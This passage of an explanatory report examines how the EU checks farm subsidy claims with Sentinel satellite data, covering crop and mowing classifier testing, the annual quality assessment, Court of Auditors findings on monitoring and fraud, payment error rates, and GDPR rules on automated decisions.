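This study's training data shows the shortage of examples for rare crops. Its random forest learned from 97,533 samples of winter wheat but only 3,807 of "other agricultural areas". *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025) tests methods meant to overcome this shortage by learning a crop from a few labelled fields. It uses parcels from three European countries in 2021. For each cloud-free observation of a parcel, the dataset gives the median pixel value in each of Sentinel-2's 13 bands.

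Researchers can also make the task easier by merging crops. *SwissCrop25* (2026), a benchmark covering Switzerland's 2019 to 2025 seasons, reduces 140 agricultural codes to 78 classes, 73 of them agricultural. This is sensible for mapping, since some codes cover very little land or describe crops that look the same from above. But if a payment depends on a distinction between merged crops, the score does not show whether the software can make it. Although Switzerland is outside the EU, its labels come from similar farm declarations.

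In their 2018 guidance for checks by monitoring, Devos and colleagues proposed that agencies derive marker rules from past seasons, using only fields where the classifier had confirmed the declared crop with the highest probability. Like removing outliers before training, this gives late-sown or patchy crops little influence on rules that agencies will later apply to them.

### When the farmer's claim is the answer key

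Every crop trial needs a correct label for each field, and most take it from the farmer. *A Modelling and Evaluation Framework for EuroCrops-Driven Sentinel-2 Crop Segmentation* (2026) uses parcels in France, Germany, Austria, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the EuroCrops collection, with labels from farmers' CAP declarations. *Benchmarking for Practice* uses the same collection. The labels in *SwissCrop25* come from land-use declarations to the cantons, and its makers warned that these record what farmers intended to plant, which may differ from what they grew.

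When the software disagrees with a farmer's claim, researchers count the disagreement as a software error, but a paying agency checking the claim suspects that the farmer got it wrong.

Suppose farmers declare the right crop on 97% of parcels and the software identifies the right crop on 95%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they name different crops. They would then agree on about 92% of parcels, so a trial that treated the declarations as correct would report 92% accuracy for the software instead of 95%. The farmer would be right on about six in ten of the parcels where they disagree.

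The bias can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If the classifier has learned a mistake that many farmers in a region make, each shared mistake counts as a correct answer in the trial.

Independent field visits would solve both problems, but they cost money. In a 2023 talk, EuroGeographics listed the lack of reference data among its main findings and concluded that nobody could properly measure how reliable a method was or compare two methods. Researchers had run many experiments, but with different images, cloud masks and training data.

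### Mowing detectors

Researchers can train a crop classifier on the crops that farmers declare, but to detect mowing they need records of what happened in each meadow and when. *Detection of mowing events from combined Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2, and Landsat 8* used detailed management records from three German test sites for the 2018 and 2019 growing periods. The researchers moved a short time window along each meadow's data and trained a neural network and a support vector machine to label each window as mown or not mown. They combined optical and radar data to miss fewer cuts under cloud.

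*Mowing detection using Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 time series* (De Vroey, de Vendictis and colleagues, 2022), which is linked to the Sen4CAP project, took a similar approach. It combined radar, which provides regular observations, with optical detection, which is more accurate, and tested the method over large areas. *Cloud gap-filling with deep learning for improved grassland monitoring* (2024) estimates the data missing because of cloud. These estimates may help a detector find more cuts, but they are weaker evidence than observations, and an official who reviews the curve needs to know which points are estimates.

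Farmers who mow less often are more likely to have every cut missed by a detector. Suppose a scheme requires at least one cut a year and a hypothetical detector finds 82% of cuts. If the misses are independent, it overlooks every cut on 18% of meadows mown once, about 3% of those mown twice, and 0.1% of those mown four times. Misses under persistent cloud are not independent, so the figures for repeated mowing would be higher in practice. Farmers who make a single late cut, as conservation schemes often require, bear most of the risk, which a test on intensively mown grassland would hardly reveal.

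Precision falls when there is little to detect, just as red classifications become less reliable when few farmers break the rules. Suppose the same detector is tested on 1,000 meadows that farmers mow three times each. It finds 2,460 of the 3,000 cuts and reports about 185 that never took place, so 93% of the cuts it reports are real. An agency then uses it on 1,000 meadows where mowing is forbidden during a third of the season, and every farmer obeys. At the same rate of false alarms, the detector would report about 60 cuts in the forbidden period, all of them wrong.

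Researchers have begun to run the kind of shared test of mowing detectors that EuroGeographics had found missing. *Grassland mowing event detection from multi-sensor time series to evaluate agri-environmental measures* (Schwieder, Lobert and colleagues, 2022), presented at a symposium in Bonn, compares models. *Mowing detection intercomparison exercise (MODCiX)* (2026), by a larger group, extends the work to algorithms across Europe.

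Each agency still sets its own thresholds, so the same algorithm can produce different error rates in two countries. ESA's *Expanding EO Use in CAP* lists differences in data quality and thresholds among the reasons results are hard to compare between member states. It also notes that many agencies lack the computing capacity and expertise to make full use of the data.

### The annual quality assessment

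Official testing began as advice from the European Commission. Before adopting checks by monitoring, an agency was supposed to find out how well machine learning recognised the crops in its region and how much small parcels affected farmers' files. Devos and colleagues then proposed weekly field observations, in which observers would follow a line with a random starting point and direction across a territory of up to 200 by 200 kilometres and look at 40 to 50 fields. They would go soon after the software had reported an event, because the traces of ploughing or mowing fade.

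These visits were meant to be separate from the handling of claims and to measure both false rejections and false acceptances. A 26-week season would yield about 1,200 observations per territory, enough to estimate an overall error rate of 5% to within about 1.3 percentage points if the fields were a random sample. The sample might not have been random, because the proposal allowed observers to favour fields that were convenient to reach. It would also include too few fields of any one rare crop to estimate that crop's error rate precisely. The researchers treated the 5% target as something to reach over time.

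*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* made an annual test compulsory. Each member state draws a representative sample of parcels, checks whether each parcel meets the conditions of every scheme the farmer applied for on it, and measures the declared area. The European Commission wanted one sample for both checks so that a hectare with both a wrong outline and a wrong verdict on the scheme conditions would not count as two errors.

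The member state itself determines the correct classification. Its staff or a contractor may visit the field, or examine images from the same calendar year if they give reliable and conclusive results. Where the AMS uses geotagged photos, a person may re-examine them to check the software's decision.

The second look is an independent check only if it relies on better evidence than the first. As with the old remote-sensing checks, a single sharp image can correct a parcel's outline but cannot show whether the farmer mowed. A checker who judges winter cover by how green the image is may repeat the software's error on a cover crop that frost has killed, and the assessment will then record the wrong decision as correct.

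Under the 2022 rules, member states could use either field visits or images. Since January 2026, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149*, they use images and visit the field "when needed". The test is also now limited to conditions the AMS can monitor, whereas it used to count wrong decisions whether or not the AMS had made them. Schemes with no such conditions are left out of the test.

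A member state's error figure may therefore improve between 2025 and 2026 because the harder conditions no longer count, even if its software has not changed. Comparing the two years would require the results for each condition.

The assessment's main results for each scheme are the area affected by wrong decisions, in hectares, the number of parcels the AMS found non-compliant, and the number that still failed after the last date for changing claims. For 2024 and 2026, member states must also verify that the AMS covered every condition they consider monitorable, and list the data they used for each condition.

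If the test reveals deficiencies, the member state proposes its own remedies in the report, such as field visits for conditions on which the AMS often reaches no conclusion. The European Commission may ask for a formal action plan if it finds progress insufficient the following year. It must ask for one if a serious deficiency shows no improvement in the second consecutive year. None of these steps requires an agency to reopen the claims of farmers whose parcels resembled the ones it got wrong.

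The reports go to the Commission, and neither the 2022 rules on the assessment nor the 2026 amendments require anyone to publish them. No national rate of false rejections under the AMS appears to be public, so nobody outside the administrations can tell whether any country meets the 2018 target of 5%. EuroGeographics reported that the Joint Research Centre's guidelines for the assessment concentrate on the process and require visual checks on a sample of parcels.

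### What a count in hectares leaves out

The official test is designed for the annual performance report, and this affects how the test counts errors. The rules require the number of hectares affected by wrong decisions, but not separate totals for wrong refusals and wrong acceptances.

If an agency wrongly accepts 40 hectares in its sample and wrongly refuses 30, the area in the performance report is 10 hectares too high, although the agency misjudged 70. The rules require member states to combine the results "to quantify the error in the number of hectares" they report, but the wording leaves unclear whether errors in opposite directions cancel out. If they do, an agency could lower its error by refusing more land that complies.

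A representative sample is also poorly suited to studying refusals. If the AMS marked 2% of a sample of 1,000 parcels red, the agency would have only 20 red parcels to study. If 10 of them turned out to be compliant, the true share of wrong results among all red parcels could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the agency would have to check nearly 400 red parcels. It could do this fairly cheaply by drawing a second sample from red parcels alone, but the rules do not require one.

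An error rate measured in hectares also doesn't show how many people are affected. Wrongly rejecting one 30-hectare field adds as much to the error as wrongly rejecting 100 parcels of 0.3 hectares. The smaller parcels are more likely to be misclassified, and each refusal may affect a different farmer, for whom objecting over a few dozen euros is hardly worth the trouble.

### The 3 million hectares corrected in 2024

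The most widely repeated figure about the AMS is that it led to corrections on more than 3 million hectares in 2024. Interreg Central Europe's *IACS 2025 Community Exchange Conference in Reims* (2025), an article about a meeting on the CAP's control systems, gives only this total. It also reports the Commission's message that member states were seeing returns on their investment and making fewer farm inspections. The corrections cover roughly 2% of the EU's farmland, which is about 157 million hectares.

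The 3 million hectares of corrected claims show that the right to amend claims is widely used, but not how often the software was right. A hectare counts as corrected whether the farmer had declared the wrong crop or had withdrawn a compliant meadow to avoid an argument. If 95% of the corrections were justified, farmers or agencies wrongly changed claims on 150,000 hectares. If 80% were justified, they did so on 600,000. Software that sent out more false warnings might even increase the total.

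Member states should have some of the data needed for a breakdown, because they must register every change to a claim so that they can trace whether it came from an AMS warning, the farmer or another source. But these records do not show whether a warning was correct.

The parcel counts in the quality assessment have the same gap. Suppose the AMS finds 10,000 non-compliant parcels, and only 2,000 still fail after the deadline for changes. For the other 8,000, some farmers will have mown after the warning or corrected a real mistake, some will have sent photos proving that the software was wrong, and some will have given up a payment they were entitled to. To separate the last group from the rest, someone would have to check a sample of the withdrawn parcels, ideally before the next crop hides the evidence.

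### From parcel errors to payments

Even a reliable error rate for parcels would not show how much money farmers lose, because crop trials count errors equally whether or not they affect payments. In Ferrara, the map labelled 1,860 wheat pixels, or nearly 19 hectares, as barley. That mistake would not reduce basic income support, because both are arable crops on eligible land. Where a country pays a supplement for a particular crop, such as soybeans, the same kind of mistake could cost the farmer the whole supplement.

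Agencies also resolve uncertain parcels by rules that have little to do with accuracy. The 2018 guidance let unresolved parcels pass if their area multiplied by the payment rate came to less than €50 in total for the farmer. Between €50 and €250, officials had to examine only a 5% sample of the parcels and could treat the rest as compliant for that year, marking them yellow at the start of the next. Above €250, an official had to decide every case.

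At a rate of €150 per hectare, a farmer with 1 unresolved hectare would probably be paid without anyone looking at the parcel, while a farmer with 2 would have an official assigned to the case. If a field visit was also inconclusive, the parcel was marked green for the year. These rules give farmers the benefit of the doubt, but they also lead to some false acceptances that no trial of the classifier would count. They don't help a farmer whose compliant parcel the software has marked red.

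The distribution of errors also matters. If a system wrongly rejects 1,000 parcels worth €100 each and the errors are spread over 1,000 farmers, each loses €100 and few would object. If the errors cluster on 50 farms because of a local drought or an unusual crop, each farmer loses €2,000 and has 20 wrong results that look like a pattern of rule-breaking.

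## What the auditors found

Member states do not appear to publish their own test results, so most outside evidence on how the checks work in practice comes from the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU budget. The Court examined checks by monitoring in 2020 and fraud in the CAP in 2022, and it estimates a payment error rate for farm and environment spending every year. In the annual audits, it checks whether agencies paid money they should not have, which is a narrower question than whether the software judged parcels correctly.

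### Four agencies in 2019

The European Court of Auditors' *Прилагане на нови технологии за повърхностни изображения* (2020) is the Bulgarian edition of Special Report 04/2020, on new imaging technologies. The auditors wanted to know whether the Commission had done enough to encourage these technologies and member states enough to use them. They visited four paying agencies already running checks by monitoring, in Flanders, Denmark, Italy and the Spanish region of Castile and León. They also surveyed the 66 agencies that handle area payments in the EU, excluding the United Kingdom, and 59 replied. They did not visit a sample of fields to check whether the software's results were correct.

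The four agencies supplied figures on how many parcels their software flagged and what happened next. The figures cover the main area payment in 2019, as the agencies had reported them by early January 2020.

| Agency | Parcels monitored | Red or yellow after automated processing | Red or yellow after a desk check | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders | 397,568 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Denmark | 506,717 | 11.2% | 11.1% | 0.1% |
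| Italy (six provinces) | 718,692 | 3.3% | 1.0% | not available |
| Castile and León | 128,479 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Desk checks removed about 70% of the flags in Italy, 57% in Flanders and a third in Castile and León, but only around 1% in Denmark. Danish officials still had about 56,000 flagged parcels after the desk stage and visited roughly 500. Parcel size probably explains part of the difference. Yellow parcels under half a hectare made up 5.7% of all Danish parcels, and so about half of the flags, but only 0.3% of the area. Denmark photographs its whole territory from the air every year, so the Commission let it check these parcels when it updated its land register.

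The colours also meant different things. In Flanders, the software sorted parcels into five classes, such as arable land, grassland and fallow. If the result contradicted the farmer's claim, the parcel turned red and an inspector was supposed to visit. If the result was unclear, the parcel turned yellow and an official first checked it on screen. Castile and León used 26 crop classes and nine others, and marked every doubtful parcel yellow, including those that might break the rules. Officials there reviewed the documents when enough money was at stake, and arranged a visit only if that did not settle the case.

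The published shares of flags that disappeared combine red and yellow, so they do not measure the rate of false rejections. The software reaches no conclusion about a yellow parcel, so an official has nothing to overturn. Some flags may also have disappeared because the sum involved was small. But when officials did look again, they often reached a conclusion that the software could not reach or had got wrong.

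In its reply, the Commission pointed out that the law did not require agencies to visit parcels that were certainly non-compliant, by which it meant red ones. Flanders visited them anyway. These visits matter because a red result is not certain until someone checks it. When few farmers break the rules, about half of the red parcels can be compliant, as the earlier example of 100,000 parcels showed.

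### Why other agencies held back

Nearly nine in ten agencies that answered the survey worried about having too many yellow parcels, which the software could not resolve. An agency used to inspecting 5% of farmers could end up with more work if the software checked all farmers and left many parcels unresolved. Small parcels were one cause, and agencies' limits for what counted as small ranged from 0.2 to 1 hectare. Extensive grazing, greenhouses and abandoned land were also hard to judge. Markers also had to suit the region. The harvest marker from the Sen4CAP project worked well in northern Europe, but in the south it could register a crop drying naturally as a harvest.

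The Commission replied that the expected surge in yellow parcels had not happened, and that the auditors had run their survey before the 2019 results were available. The table partly supports the first point, because none of the agencies with figures visited more than 1% of its parcels. But these agencies had volunteered, and for the main area payment it was often enough to show that the land was in some kind of agricultural use. Their results are weaker evidence about a compulsory system that also has to check winter cover and mowing dates.

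Uncertainty about how the Commission would check farm spending was an equally common worry and a serious obstacle for 52 of the 59 agencies. After such a check, the Commission can demand that a country return some of its farm funds, which officials call a financial correction. Detailed rules existed for on-the-spot checks, but an agency that used monitoring had to design much of its method itself and might learn years later that the Commission rejected it. Some of the agencies the auditors visited wanted the Commission to approve their methods in advance. It declined, but wrote to those using monitoring in 2019 that it was willing to discuss serious problems and look for solutions. It told the auditors that these letters were not advance guarantees.

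The auditors also found that the Commission's technical guidance left out basic features of quality control, including how many parcels an agency should test, how to choose them and what to report. The guidance set the €50 and €250 thresholds for following up yellow parcels, but the Commission had compared only the €250 threshold with the cost of a field visit.

Cost and a lack of expertise also held agencies back. Some lacked staff who could process long series of satellite images or train a model. The Commission offered them subsidised access to four cloud platforms, at €120,000 per platform, but most of the agencies that the auditors visited only tested the platforms and used their own systems for the actual work. The EU had also put nearly €94 million into 34 research projects on monitoring farmland with Sentinel data, but the auditors found only three that had contributed directly to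 monitoring CAP payments.

### The weak coverage of environmental rules

In 2019, no agency used checks by monitoring for the environmental conditions attached to payments (then called cross-compliance) or for environmental schemes under rural development. The Commission considered monitoring fully suitable for only one of the seven relevant land standards and for none of the three legal requirements that applied to land.

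Agencies can often check only part of a rule with Sentinel data. The data can show that a catch crop is present, but not that it contains two species, as the rule required. They can show a buffer strip only if it is more than 20 metres wide, and they can't show whether anyone sprayed pesticide on it. They can show when a farmer mowed a meadow, but not whether he then took the bales away. If an agency still has to send an inspector to look at the bales, automating the mowing check saves little.

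Inspection results on these conditions differed widely between agencies. For three standards that satellites could help to check, the auditors counted 18 agencies that had found no breaches in 2017 and 15 that had found breaches by more than 5% of farmers. The rules varied by country, but differences that large probably also reflect how thoroughly inspectors looked. If so, better monitoring would at first raise the number of recorded breaches, even if farmers changed nothing.

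That prospect worried the Danish agency, which thought farmers would accept monitoring of these rules only if penalties were phased in. Inspectors checked just over 2% of EU farmers in 2017, and agencies cut the aid of one in five of those checked, by 2.6% on average. Checking everyone could multiply the number of cuts many times, but by less than fifty, because agencies pick part of the sample for its higher risk.

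### The recommendations and the replies

The auditors recommended that the Commission use checks by monitoring as a key control system after 2020. To support this, it should keep a catalogue of good technical practice, set up a framework for assessing quality, and give agencies a place to share data and processing. They also recommended that it find out what was preventing the use of new technology to check compliance with environmental rules, and draw up a plan to remove the obstacles where this was worth the cost. They set a deadline of December 2021 for all of this. The Commission accepted every recommendation and said the 2019 results had not confirmed the obstacles that agencies described in the survey.

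In their response, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on Special Report No 04/2020* (2020), the governments saw a chance to prevent breaches instead of punishing farmers afterwards, but noted the cost of running old and new systems side by side. They asked the Commission for guidelines that would help agencies take the right decisions and reduce the risk of financial corrections. They made no request about farmers whom the system wrongly classified as non-compliant.

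Take-up stayed low while checks by monitoring were voluntary. They covered 5.7% of the area receiving direct payments at the end of 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Commission’s response to fraud in the Common Agricultural Policy* (2022), and the Commission put the figure at 13.1% a year later. Most of the EU's farmland therefore went from almost no automated monitoring to compulsory monitoring within one or two seasons.

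### Frauds that leave the field looking normal

The 2022 audit covered fraud in all CAP spending, and the auditors treated satellite checks as one of several remedies. They reviewed documents in France, Italy and Slovakia and used surveys, data on reported fraud and cases from OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office.

The auditors found that the land register and its cross-checks had made it difficult to claim too many hectares or to claim the same hectare twice. Fraudsters had adapted by illegally obtaining eligible land and claiming for it correctly. Public land and private land with unclear ownership were the easiest targets.

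In one Italian case, staff at centres that help farmers with their applications entered "false farmers" in the paying agency's database. Some applications relied on leases whose tenants had died or knew nothing about them. OLAF recommended recovering about €32 million. In Slovakia, companies had claimed land for years without valid leases, and the national authority checked the right to the land only when two claims overlapped. OLAF thought the overpayments could exceed €1 million.

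Monitoring does little against this kind of fraud and may even help it. If someone claims a public meadow that a neighbour mows, the mowing marker detects a cut and the parcel is marked green. The satellite data correctly show that somebody farmed the meadow, but the payment depends on who had the right to claim it. The overlap check can help only if the neighbour claims the meadow too.

Only documents can settle whether a farmer has a right to the land, and few agencies routinely ask for them. EU law does not oblige farmers to prove this right when they apply. Of the 47 agencies that answered the auditors, eight, in two member states, said they checked it in every case. Nine said they checked it only when claims overlapped, and the rest checked overlapping claims but also made targeted checks, for example on land claimed for the first time. In 2021, after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice,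 the Commission advised member states not to limit their checks to overlapping claims.

Invented animals are just as hard to detect from above. In France, OLAF found claims for herds that did not exist, and for mountain parcels on steep cliffs or without water, pens or feeding facilities. A good aerial image might have shown the cliffs, but checking the herds would have required counting the animals or comparing the claims with livestock records, because lightly grazed and ungrazed pasture can have nearly the same curve. In Poland, a dairy farmer received €17,000 for buying heifers from his father, to whom he had just sold a similar number. The animals never left the cowshed that father and son shared.

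Satellite data would have been more useful in another Slovak case, from 2014. A company claimed that subcontractors had mowed and maintained its grassland, and the agency suspected that the contracts were forged. A court found the applicant guilty, which prevented a loss of €140,000. The AMS is designed to detect missed mowing, provided that clouds do not hide the meadow at the wrong time.

The Greek scandal is mainly another case about whether claimants had a right to the land they declared. In 2025 the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget, was investigating payments by OPEKEPE, the Greek paying agency, to people who had declared pasture they neither owned nor leased. That year the government decided to abolish the agency and transfer its work to the tax authority. The move makes sense for this type of fraud because a tax authority has records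 of property, leases and income, which satellites cannot provide.

Such records help only if they are consistent. On 30 September 2026, AlphaTV's *«Βατερλώ» με τους ελέγχους* (2026) reported on new Commission findings about Greek farm subsidies and described ongoing problems. Different state services had given the Commission's auditors contradictory data. An official reviewing a suspicious claim may therefore have the time and authority to refuse it but still not know which register is correct.

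### From suspicious parcels to suspicious farmers

The auditors nevertheless saw promise in automated checks as a way to find fraud. They argued that monitoring everyone deters cheating and that the data can provide "red flags" for investigation. Estonia's agency, which had used machine learning on satellite images to check mowing, believed farmers had become more careful because they knew the checks covered every parcel. That is plausible, but it is the agency's own impression, and the auditors gave no before-and-after figures.

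Another agency, which the auditors did not name, used an algorithm to find parcels at risk of irregular claims, then picked out companies with many of them. This could expose organised fraud that no single parcel would reveal, but it could also flag honest farms, because the software's mistakes tend to cluster on farms with an unusual crop or a local drought. An official who opens such a farm's file already knows the farm was flagged as a fraud risk, and may need to see the weather records before the list of parcels.

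The auditors suspected fraud in 17 of the 101 CAP payments in which they had found errors between 2018 and 2020. They passed 12 of these cases to OLAF. In the other five, investigations or recovery were already under way, or the sums were too small. The auditors recommended that the Commission help agencies with the future AMS, promote fraud-detection tools and share good practice in using artificial intelligence to spot patterns.

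### How the payment error rate works

Those 101 payments came from the yearly audits that produce the payment error rate. The auditors draw a sample of payments from the EU budget and test whether the recipients met the conditions. They use monetary unit sampling, which selects payments in proportion to their size, so a payment of €100,000 is ten times as likely to be chosen as one of €10,000. They then calculate a range that should contain the true rate with 95% confidence and publish its midpoint. They treat a rate above 2% as material, meaning large enough to matter.

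The auditors tested 698 CAP payments between 2018 and 2020 and found errors they could quantify in about one in seven. Over the same years, the error rate for farm and environment spending fell from 2.4% to 2.0%. This rate is much lower than one in seven because most of the faulty payments were only partly wrong. With this kind of sampling, the two figures imply that the average faulty payment was too high by roughly 15%.

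The rate has since risen. It was 2.2% for 2023 and 2.6% for 2024, according to the European Court of Auditors' *2024 EU audit in brief*, and 3.9% for 2025, according to the Greek farming site Agronews (*Τροφή για σκέψη ενόψει Πολυετούς τα σφάλματα από 2,6% στο 3,9%*). The auditors adopted their reports on 2025 in July 2026, according to the Latvian edition (European Court of Auditors, *Gada pārskati par ES budžeta izpildi 2025. finanšu gadā*, 2026), and published them on 8 October. The rate for the whole budget was 3.8%, and the auditors gave EU spending an adverse opinion, their term for widespread problems, for the seventh year in a row (Apelblat, *The devil in the details*, 2026).

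These figures cover much more than the payments that the AMS checks. They include investment grants to farms and food companies, market measures and some environmental spending outside the CAP. The main problems in 2024 were administrative errors and ineligible costs or projects, according to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*. Inspectors cannot use satellite images to check whether a new barn cost as much as the invoice states.

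The auditors found direct payments to farmers free of material error in 2024, but that finding did not cover eco-schemes. Eco-schemes tend to have the conditions that satellites check least reliably, such as winter cover or a particular mix of plants. For other direct payments, the auditors had found the land register and its cross-checks effective before the AMS existed, so the AMS had fewer errors to remove.

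### Does more monitoring mean fewer errors?

The Commission and the auditors both expected monitoring to prevent errors. A farmer who mows after a warning, or withdraws the field from the claim, corrects the error before any money is paid. If many farmers did this, the error rate should have fallen as monitoring spread.

It did not fall. The comparison must be shifted by one year because agencies pay most direct aid between December and June, and the EU charges it to the following year's budget.

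| Budget year | Payment error rate, farm and environment | Season of most direct payment claims | Satellite checks in that season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.4% | 2017 | No checks by monitoring |
| 2020 | 2.0% | 2019 | 15 agencies, for some schemes |
| 2023 | 2.2% | 2022 | Last year of the voluntary system |
| 2024 | 2.6% | 2023 | First year of the AMS, incomplete in some countries |
| 2025 | 3.9% | 2024 | AMS due to cover all area-based schemes |

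This table alone cannot show whether the AMS made things worse or better. The reform that made the AMS compulsory also introduced the eco-schemes and changed many of the conditions, so farmers and agencies were learning new rules in the same years.

Chance also affects the reported error rates more than their decimal places suggest. Suppose the auditors test 230 CAP payments in a year, about the average for 2018 to 2020, and 15% of all payments contain errors. Nine in ten of the incorrect payments are 5% too high, and in the tenth case the farmer was not entitled to any of the money. The true error rate is then 2.2%, but 95% of such samples would give a result between about 0.6% and 3.8%. Under these assumptions, a change from 2.2% to 2.6% is well within the range of chance, and even the jump to 3.9% may be partly due to chance.

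The AMS could also work well without lowering the overall error rate much. Direct payments made up about 71% of CAP spending between 2018 and 2020. If 1% of that money was paid in error and the overall rate was 2.6%, the rate for all other spending would be about 6.5%. Halving the errors in direct payments would then lower the overall rate only to about 2.2%. The AMS also covers land-based rural development payments, so the reduction could be somewhat larger. But it does not cover investment grants, which the Commission ranks in its own risk assessments among the spending most exposed to fraud.

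A better test would compare the error rate for area payments alone, separating the conditions that the AMS monitors from those it does not. Countries with technical difficulties could postpone part of the system until 2024, so in principle one could also compare early and late starters. But the auditors' sample of some 230 payments a year across 27 countries is too small for that, with fewer than nine per country on average.

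### The payments that nobody samples

In the earlier example of 1,000 parcels, the agency's 18 wrong refusals did not show up in the payment error rate because the auditors define an error as money paid out of the EU budget "for which the payment conditions were not met". They also count mistakes by national administrations, but only "errors detrimental to the EU budget".

The way the auditors select payments also helps keep wrongly refused claims out of their error rate. A farmer whose whole claim was refused received no payment, so the auditors have nothing to sample. A farmer who lost part of a claim can be sampled, but the smaller payment makes this less likely. If the auditors do pick that payment, they test whether the farmer was entitled to the sum received, and a finding that the farmer should have received more would not add to the error rate.

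In 2020, when describing the Commission's error targets for the software, the European Court of Auditors noted that false rejections (wrong red results) had little effect on the EU budget because the farmer would probably appeal. The auditors gave no evidence for this assumption. It is doubtful where little money is at stake, which must often be the case because two-thirds of EU farms have less than 5 hectares.

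On paper, the targets favoured the farmer, because they allowed fewer false rejections than false acceptances. But for an agency, false acceptances carry the greater risk. If it pays for parcels that break the rules, the Commission can demand money back, which is what most agencies told the auditors they feared. Wrong refusals bring no such demand, though a farmer may decide to sue, and the survey listed the risk of legal action by farmers among the possible obstacles.

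An official who wrongly accepts a doubtful parcel might contribute to a correction worth millions for the whole country, while wrongly rejecting it usually leads only to a letter and perhaps a hearing for the agency. National auditors do not offset this imbalance. Each member state appoints a certification body to review its paying agency every year, but that body's opinion covers the legality and regularity of expenditure, which leaves out money the agency refused to pay.

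## What the law requires of automated decisions and human review

The auditors count only money that agencies paid out, so their work does not protect a farmer whose compliant meadow the satellite check marked red. Her protection has to come from data protection law, the general duties of public authorities, the farm rules and possibly the EU's AI Act. These laws leave gaps, because some apply only if no human took part in the decision, and data protection law does not cover farms run as companies.

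### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies when agencies handle data about farmers, as the EU's main CAP regulation confirms. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU read this right as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains.

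The GDPR does not define "solely". In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that a person's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. On that view, if an official approves red parcels in batches without examining them, the decision is still solely automated.

The condition about effects is easier to meet. Refusing a farmer money that the law entitles them to has a legal effect, however small the sum. The same guidelines give the denial of child or housing benefit as an example. Read literally, the condition also covers the automatic approval of a green parcel, because approval gives the farmer a right to payment. On this reading, an agency needs a legal basis for automating its approvals as well as its refusals.

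The GDPR protects only natural persons. It covers a farmer who claims in her own name but not a limited company, even if one family runs it. Whether it covers partnerships is less clear. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by a German farming partnership, Volker und Markus Schecke, about the online publication of its CAP payments. The court held that a legal person could rely on the fundamental right to data protection only to the extent that its official name identifies a natural person, as this one did. The GDPR came later, and its preamble excludes data about legal persons, including their names, so the ruling may not apply under the GDPR.

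### When a score counts as the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions. If so, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation of an automated decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

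The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap. It held that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score, and that producing a score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it. It noted the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the result depended on that finding about what lenders did in practice.

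The case involved three parties, whereas a paying agency often both runs the software and decides on the claim. But the reasoning fits an agency that gets its scores from a contractor, as the Dutch one does, or a payments department that acts on parcels a monitoring department has marked red. In those situations, a court would want to know how often officials depart from the software's result.

That figure means little without the error rate. If 95% of red parcels break the rules, a careful official will confirm about 190 out of 200, which is close to the 200 confirmed by an official who confirms every red result. If only half break the rules, a careful official will reverse about 100, and one who reverses two is plainly not reviewing. Agencies do not publish how often red parcels turn out to be compliant, so a farmer will find it hard to prove that the review of her claim was nominal.

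Warnings are harder to classify. If a farmer withdraws a meadow from her claim after a warning, the agency has not refused anything and can argue that she made the decision herself. She could answer that the Court's broad reading includes measures that significantly affect a person. The agency probably has the better argument if she had a realistic chance to contest the warning, but its argument is weaker if it corrected the claim itself, as the rules allow, and left her to object.

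### Decisions that a law authorises

Article 22 of the GDPR permits solely automated decisions when a contract requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards. Only the last basis is realistic for a paying agency. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, the safeguards must include appropriate statistical procedures, measures to minimise and correct errors, and protection against discrimination. They must also include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give one's point of view and to challenge the decision. The Court drew on the GDPR's preamble, because Article 22 lists those three rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

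The CAP rules probably do not give an agency a sufficient legal basis to refuse payment without an official's involvement. The European Commission's 2022 rules favour automated analysis but do not expressly allow such refusals. The main regulation requires "effective examination of complaints" but does not specify that a person must do it. An agency that automates refusals would be safer relying on national law.

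The Netherlands has such a law in Article 40 of its GDPR implementation act, which lifts the prohibition for automated decisions that do not involve profiling, if they are necessary for a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. The agency must take suitable protective measures, but the act specifies human intervention only for organisations that are not public authorities. A citizen can instead object to a decision, and the authority must then reconsider it. After SCHUFA, this is probably enough only if a person reconsiders the decision, which matters for the rejections the Dutch agency issued without human review.

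The exception also depends on what counts as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, reliability or behaviour. Under the 2018 guidelines, a speeding fine based only on speed camera evidence does not necessarily involve profiling, but it would if the authority tracked the driver's habits over time and used them to set the amount.

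A red parcel for a missing cut resembles the camera fine, because the software assesses one meadow against one rule. The AMS, however, follows a whole season of the farmer's work, and a crop classifier treats a field much as SCHUFA treated a person, placing it in a group with similar characteristics and expecting similar behaviour. The camera is probably the closer comparison as long as the software assesses only land. It no longer fits if an agency ranks farmers by their number of suspicious parcels, as one agency in the 2022 fraud audit did with companies, and lets the ranking influence its decisions.

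Under Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. The authority must also consider relevant facts the person provides that the automated process would miss. The states, whose agencies pay farmers, have largely similar acts. A German agency would have difficulty automating penalties, because deciding whether a farmer was at fault, or whether a drought was severe enough to excuse her, requires judgement, whereas checking whether an index fell below 0.2 leaves little to assess.

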